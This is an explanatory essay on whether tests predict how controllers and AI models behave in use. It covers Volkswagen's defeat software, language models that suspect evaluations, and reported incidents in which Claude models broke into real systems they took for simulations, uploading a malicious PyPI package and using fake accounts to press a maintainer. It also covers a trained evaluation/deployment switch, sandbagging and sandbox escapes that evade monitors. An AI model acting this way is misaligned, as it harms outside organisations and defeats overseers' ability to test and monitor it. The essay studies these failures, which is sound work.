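*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) deals with time delays and forces missing from the model. The engineer starts with a reference control loop known to behave well, then calculates the farthest the loop with the network could deviate from it.

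The toy plant from earlier, next x = x + 0.1u, is simple enough to show the idea. Suppose that the real machine follows

next x = x + 0.1u + w

where w stands for everything the model leaves out and is never larger than 0.03 in either direction. Suppose also that a verifier has shown that the network's command u is always within 0.2 of −x. The reference loop uses exactly −x and has no w, so each step multiplies its state by 0.9. At each step, the gap between the two loops also shrinks to 0.9 of its size, then grows by at most 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.05. If both loops start from the same state, the gap can never exceed

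0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.5

A reference loop that starts within 0.5 of zero stays there, so any real machine whose w stays within 0.03 never leaves the safe range from −1 to 1. If w could reach 0.1, the limit on the gap would rise to 1.2 and the proof would fail. A wider bound on w covers more machines but makes any guarantee harder to prove.

The full method uses a Lyapunov function to find such limits for more complicated loops. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* reports that the calculated limits held for a single-link robot arm and for the guidance of an Apollo lander. At least the lander must have been simulated, so that test could confirm the mathematics but not whether the limits hold for a real spacecraft. Zenati and Aouf (2026) have since published the method in a control journal.

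Only measurement can show that w stays within 0.03. The engineer calculates w after each step by subtracting the position the model predicted from the one the machine reached. If w stays within 0.03 throughout 3,000 randomly chosen runs, the zero-failure bound implies with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 would exceed it. Supporting a claim of one in a billion would take three billion runs, so a proof that relies on measured bounds is still limited by the number of runs that can be tested.

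But measuring w has two advantages over counting failures. First, it shows how much margin is left, so a largest value of 0.005 is far more reassuring than one of 0.029. Second, the measurements describe the machine rather than the network, so they remain useful after engineers retrain the network, as long as the new network does not drive the machine into unmeasured conditions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

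In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an ambitious version of this reply called "guaranteed safe AI". Developers would build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, including its uncertainties, and specify which outcomes are acceptable. An AI system would then need a proof that, according to the model, the risk of harm stays below a set limit. Dickson criticised this proposal, among others.

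The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, based its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple, on a similar plan. In November 2025, the programme stopped planning to fund specialised AI for this work. As Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities. The programme moved £18 million into mathematical tools that such models could use.

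By May 2026, the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a less ambitious political aim. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such proofs. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall as a demonstration.

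ARIA chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and results come quickly. Dickson's objection is also weaker there, since a program is already a system of symbols. An earlier DARPA programme showed that verified software could withstand sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Success with a firewall would be little evidence that anyone can model a power grid accurately enough. Ammann lists energy, transport and medical devices as later targets, and wants monitors that check during operation whether observations still fit the model. AI may make the proofs much easier to produce, but engineers will still need measurements from the real grid or device.

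### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

The margin of error on a simulated result usually reflects only the number of runs. *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2019) argues that it should also reflect uncertainty in the data behind the simulator. Suppose a simulator makes cars cut in on one trip in 10,000 because its developers saw 25 cases in 250,000 recorded trips. Chance alone could make that rate wrong by about 40% in either direction. If all the crashes come from cut-ins, the estimated crash rate is just as uncertain, however many trips the developers simulate. Huang and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly refitting the traffic model to resampled data and reweighting the existing runs instead of running new ones. Their method assumes that the model has the right general form.

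Real trials can correct errors in the form of the model too. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The team then sets up 100 randomly chosen cases both in the simulator and on the real robot. In these paired trials, the robot succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The simulator is therefore too optimistic by about 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

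0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82

The standard error of this estimate is

√(s_d²/n + s_f²/N)

where n is the number of pairs, N the number of other simulated runs, s_d the standard deviation of the difference between the real and simulated results within a pair, and s_f the standard deviation of the simulated results. With 10,000 simulated runs, the second term is tiny, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

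How often the two results in a pair disagree matters most. If they disagree in only 8 cases, all of them successes in simulation and failures in reality, the 95% margin of error is about 5.3 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone would give a margin of 7.8 points, and it would take about 215 real trials to reach 5.3 points without a simulator. But the same averages could also come from 20 disagreements, 14 in that direction and 6 in the other. The margin would then be 8.6 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the simulator.

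Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined real and simulated trials to evaluate a robot arm that picks up objects, using confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One test measured how well a network trained only to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the width of the interval for the network's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method saved over 25% of the real trials needed to get an interval that narrow without simulation.

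For a larger model that follows written instructions, the saving was just over 20%. When Badithela and colleagues limited its test to three easier starting positions, the simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated, and the simulator gave no benefit.

The method assumes that the paired and simulated cases come from the same source. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition because the extra simulated objects came from existing digital libraries. The method is also of little use for rare failures. Even if 100 pairs agree perfectly, the simulator could still be wrong about up to 3% of cases, which is far too many to support a claim that the robot fails once in 10,000 runs.

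### Evidence that would settle the question for one machine

Engineers can first find out which parts of the model matter by widening each bound until the proof fails, or by changing each simulator setting until the results get worse. If k₁ is 3.2, for example, the pendulum can weigh anything up to 0.65 kg, so an ordinary kitchen scale is accurate enough to check it. The motor's response may need much more careful measurement, both when the motor is cold and after an hour's use.

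The most convincing test is to write down the model's predictions and their bounds before running the real machine. Some runs should use conditions drawn at random from the operating domain, because only those support a claim about how often the model is wrong. Others should test the edges of the domain, such as the heaviest load or the most worn parts, where the model is most likely to be wrong. The network should run on the processor it will use in service. A single confirmed result outside the bounds shows that the bounds are wrong, though the machine may still be safe. Because parts wear out, the comparison has to continue once the machine is in use.

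Bounding the difference between the model and the real machine is feasible for a pendulum, and probably for a robot arm in a cage. It is much harder for a car in a city, where the model must also account for other drivers and pedestrians. Bounds wide enough to cover everything they might do would make any useful proof impossible, and narrower bounds would sometimes be wrong. Developers of driverless cars therefore still need to test their cars on real roads, however good their simulators become.

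## Does the controller behave in use as it did in the test?

Testing the real machine removes doubts about the simulator, but the results apply to normal use only if the controller does not respond to the test itself. If it does, a million more test runs will only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely. The pendulum's network receives too little information to behave differently when tested, but a controller with a few more inputs can do so without any intelligence.

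### Volkswagen's engine software

In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on American roads with portable equipment on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagen models had passed the official test, which is done in a laboratory with the car's wheels on rollers.

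The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that Volkswagen's engine software detected the official emissions test from readings such as speed and steering wheel position, and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. In 2017 Moritz Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the code, which compared the car's progress with the speed schedules of official tests.

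Engineers wrote those rules, and the controller needed no intelligence to follow them. It only compared sensor readings with stored values. A thousand more laboratory tests would still not have shown that it behaved differently on the road, because each pass was equally likely whether it did or not (a likelihood ratio of 1). Researchers found the difference by driving on the road, before they knew anything about the mechanism.

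A controller can also depend on a feature of the test that nobody meant to matter. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) simulated agents that had to cross a grid to a goal without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts had a bridge lined with guardrails. One agent avoided the lava whether or not there were guardrails, while another avoided it only where there were plenty of them and otherwise took a dangerous shortcut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In new layouts, only half of which had guardrails, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

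Santos-Grueiro specified how these agents behave, so the simulation doesn't show how often training would produce an agent like the second. The CoinRun networks, however, did learn a similar dependence on the coin's usual position through training. The second agent must have failed in about 97% of layouts without guardrails, so testing it in even one of them would probably have exposed it, but the tester would first have to suspect that guardrails mattered.

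### A model that suspects a test

A language-model agent receives far more clues about whether it is being tested than an engine controller does. It reads instructions, file names and messages, any of which may look different in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. Its paper *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

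This figure measures a tendency to suspect tests, not an ability to recognise them. Every case was a test, so a model that raised the suspicion in every task would score 100%. Measuring the ability also requires the rate in real use. Suppose the model raises the suspicion in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks. The rate of any behaviour that depends only on whether the model raises the suspicion can then differ between tests and real use by at most 6 percentage points. If the model raised it in 5% of real tasks, the difference could be as large as 91 points.

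The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changes how a model behaves. A model may note that it could be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. To find out whether the suspicion matters, evaluators have to vary the clues that suggest a test and compare the results. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's study, says that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

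A low figure would not be fully reassuring either, because a model may not write down everything that affects its decisions. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested managed only 6-minute problems. A model that can reason this much without writing could presumably also take into account a suspicion it had not written down.

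### Models that took real systems for a simulation

The opposite mistake, treating real systems as simulated ones, has already done harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

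Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), largely accepted such statements. The September assessment corrected that account and acknowledged that the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the recorded session and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier part of the session were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever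 way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model checked its surroundings at length and decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

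AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, during a security test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

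These cases matter for interpreting bad test results, because a developer might dismiss one on the grounds that the model knew it was in a simulation. In Anthropic's own recreation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Suppose that a model acts harmfully in 30% of the tasks that it takes for simulations and never in any others. Its failure rate in use is then

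0.3 × the share of real tasks that it takes for simulations

If that share is 1 in 10,000, the model acts harmfully in 3 of every 100,000 real tasks. Nobody has measured the share, and biased reasoning could make it highest in tasks that the model can finish only by acting harmfully. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

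Good test results are also ambiguous. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have been more aware that they were being evaluated.

### Two systems that pass the same tests

In February 2026, two papers tried to state precisely what testing can't show about such systems. Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

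- The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only in a finite set of situations.
- The possible systems include some whose behaviour depends on clues about whether they are in a test.
- Two of the possible systems behave identically in every test situation and differently elsewhere.

The theorem shows that no behavioural test of this kind can distinguish those two systems. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the system's responses. These probabilities are the same for both systems, so each possible record has the same probability under either one.

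The third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. It is easy to satisfy in theory, since one can always describe a system that matches a safe one on a finite list of situations and differs elsewhere. Passing the tests does not change the odds between the two systems, so the practical disagreement is about how likely training was to produce each one, which the theorem does not address.

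Santos-Grueiro offers an experiment as evidence that such systems are plausible. Using about 1,500 examples, he trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to give one label when its opening instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the same opening instructions, it gave the right label every time. With reworded instructions, it gave the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases, and the evaluation label about as often under deployment instructions as under evaluation instructions.

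The experiment shows that a developer can easily train such a switch on purpose. Santos-Grueiro also argues that the result undermines the hope that training favours simple, consistent behaviour. The support for this second conclusion is much weaker, because every training example rewarded the switch directly and the switch failed when the wording changed.

### How long a rare context can stay hidden

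Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a system that behaves exactly like a safe one except in some triggering context. The context has probability e in each test sample and a higher probability d in use. The probability that m independent samples all miss it is

(1 − e)ᵐ

If e is 1 in 100,000 and the evaluator draws 10,000 samples, the chance of never meeting the context is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The evaluator needs about 3/e samples, or 300,000, to have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, as in the zero-failure bound.

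Now suppose that the context comes up in one real session in five and that the unsafe system always fails in it. The failure rate in use is then either zero, if the system is safe, or 20%. When the samples miss the context, they provide no evidence either way. The best compromise is to estimate 10%, which is wrong by ten percentage points in both cases. Since this happens about 90% of the time, the average error is about nine points. Srivastava proves a more cautious general bound, under which the average error for at least one of the two systems is no smaller than

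(dL/4) × (1 − e)ᵐ

where L is the difference between the failure rates inside and outside the context. Here the bound is about 4.5 points. Butler and Finelli's argument against testing concerned failure rates around one in a billion, but in this example a fault that affects a fifth of all real sessions will probably survive 10,000 tests.

A controller can behave differently in use than in its tests without recognising that it is being tested. One of Srivastava's examples is a car that was tested in very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Its developers could solve that problem by testing in snow. If a system can recognise tests, however, the triggering context may be the absence of any sign of a test. Then e is close to zero by design, and collecting more samples of the same kind hardly helps.

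Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each input based on earlier answers. If the triggering inputs are scattered as if at random among all possible inputs, choosing cleverly does not help, and an evaluator who makes 10,000 attempts still has at most a 10% chance of finding one. But triggering inputs scattered like this would on average be just as rare in use, so the guaranteed error falls to about two in a million. Another theorem restores the large gap by using cryptography. It requires a secret key that the deployment environment holds and the evaluator lacks. This is a reasonable model of deliberate sabotage but not of ordinary training.

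For ordinary models, the most important assumption is that the system behaves perfectly outside the triggering context. Srivastava says that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The Claude incidents suggest that warning signs can be visible but easy to underrate. Anthropic had already published milder examples of both faults, such as a model that justified fixing prices in a business test after calling it unethical. Its pre-release testing still gave no sign that Mythos 5's faults were so severe.

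### An outside review of a safety case

Test awareness is a particular problem for a safety case that relies on what a model can't do. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). They argued that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert, and they used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

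An argument from inability avoids the harder task of proving that a model has good goals. It also partly addresses test awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test can't deliberately hide its abilities in one. But a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining DeepMind's argument that Gemini lacks the abilities needed for scheming (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They considered the tests moderate evidence that Gemini did not show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in deployment. They also found no proof that the model had not been sandbagging.

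The reviewers' strongest objection was to DeepMind's claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both accidents required only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary checks, with no concealment.

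The reviewers' threshold for severe harm was $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike example is convincing, since the estimated losses were at least $2 billion in Britain alone, but Knight Capital's loss falls short. Neither example shows whether a model could cause such damage deliberately without first arousing suspicion. Still, getting a single change through review may be enough, and that takes much less stealth than a long campaign.

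Barrett and colleagues raised two broader objections. First, overseeing an AI system differs from overseeing an employee, because the system works faster, may produce more than people can read, and can repeat one mistake across many copies. Second, tests of the finished model can't replace evidence about the organisation that builds and runs it, which aviation and nuclear regulators also require.

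Developers have been advised to state which decision a safety case supports, define severe harm, and describe the system and where it will run. "Internal deployment" at Google, for instance, could mean use by one research team or by about 185,000 employees. Reviewers should work out how the system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't miss what the developer missed. Developers should also state what evidence would invalidate the case, because it depends on the system lacking some abilities that they are trying to improve.

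The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release. Some of the documents they said were missing may exist inside the company. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough for outsiders to criticize.

### Testing with material from real use

The Volkswagen case suggests testing a system where it normally works. For a language model, evaluators can begin with recordings of real sessions instead of invented scenarios, as Anthropic did when it restarted models partway through the incidents. Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for what realism can achieve. For a single action, the difference V between the probability of any behaviour in tests and in use satisfies

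V ≤ √(2I)

where I is the information that the system's inputs carry about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units and taking tests and real use as equally likely. If I is zero, V is zero too. Keeping V below ten percentage points requires I to be at most 0.005. Keeping it below 1 in 10,000 requires I to be at most five billionths, and nobody could check the realism of a test that finely.

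Recordings also cover only what happened in the original session. Once the model does something else, the evaluators have to simulate how websites, files and people respond. This again raises the question of whether the simulator is accurate, and an unrealistic response may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Evaluators can check whether tests predict use by comparing how often a minor fault occurs in each, choosing a fault common enough to count. Suppose an agent edits files against instructions in 3% of 10,000 test sessions and 3% of 10,000 real ones. At 95% confidence, the two underlying rates then differ by less than about half a percentage point. This would be good evidence that the agent treats tests and real work alike for that fault, but weaker evidence that it would do so for a serious attack, where the stakes and the clues to whether it is being tested are different.

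### Watching the system after release

Monitoring observes real behaviour, so it does not depend on tests resembling use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal agents. It starts with probes of the network's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and human staff.

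A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. One monitor, which reads models' written reasoning after they have acted, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, however, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents.

Monitoring only a model's actions has limits too. 凤凰网 reports that AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes (isolated computing environments) under this kind of monitoring. Mythos 5.2, tested in a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, refused in 64% of all its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex operations.

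*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Developers therefore need to know how often a monitor misses planted failures before they rely on it, as they do with an automated search.

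### Evidence from inside the model

Reading the code explained the Volkswagen results because engineers had written the rules into it. Mechanistic interpretability has so far been much less conclusive about the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's analysis of internal activity weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or more confident than that state justified.

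Srivastava proves that evaluators can measure the failure rate in use with a probe that detects the triggering context, provided they have samples from real use and know how often the probe is wrong. Even with a perfect probe, the theorem gives about 990,000 samples as sufficient to estimate the rate within one percentage point at 95% confidence. If evaluators could recognise failures in those samples, they could get the same accuracy by counting failures in about 18,500 of them. Much of what the theorem achieves therefore depends on access to real use. A probe is more valuable when it can show, during a test, that the model is treating the situation as a test.

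### Are most faults ordinary bugs?

A system that behaves well only in tests is a frightening possibility, but most known failures have more ordinary causes. Neither deception nor test awareness caused the failures of the CrowdStrike update and Knight Capital's code, or led Waymo's cars into closed freeway lanes. One can argue that better test coverage and more careful engineering would prevent most harm, and that theorems about deceptive systems distract from that work. Santos-Grueiro agrees that behavioural tests are indispensable for filtering out clearly incompetent systems.

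The Claude incidents support much of this view. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been disconnected from the internet as intended. Once the researchers built a test with the right features, Mythos 5 misbehaved most of the time, so suspecting a simulation did not make the model behave well.

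But Anthropic built that test only after the damage. Its earlier tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. The company has since added one to its pre-release testing, and thinks other gaps probably remain.
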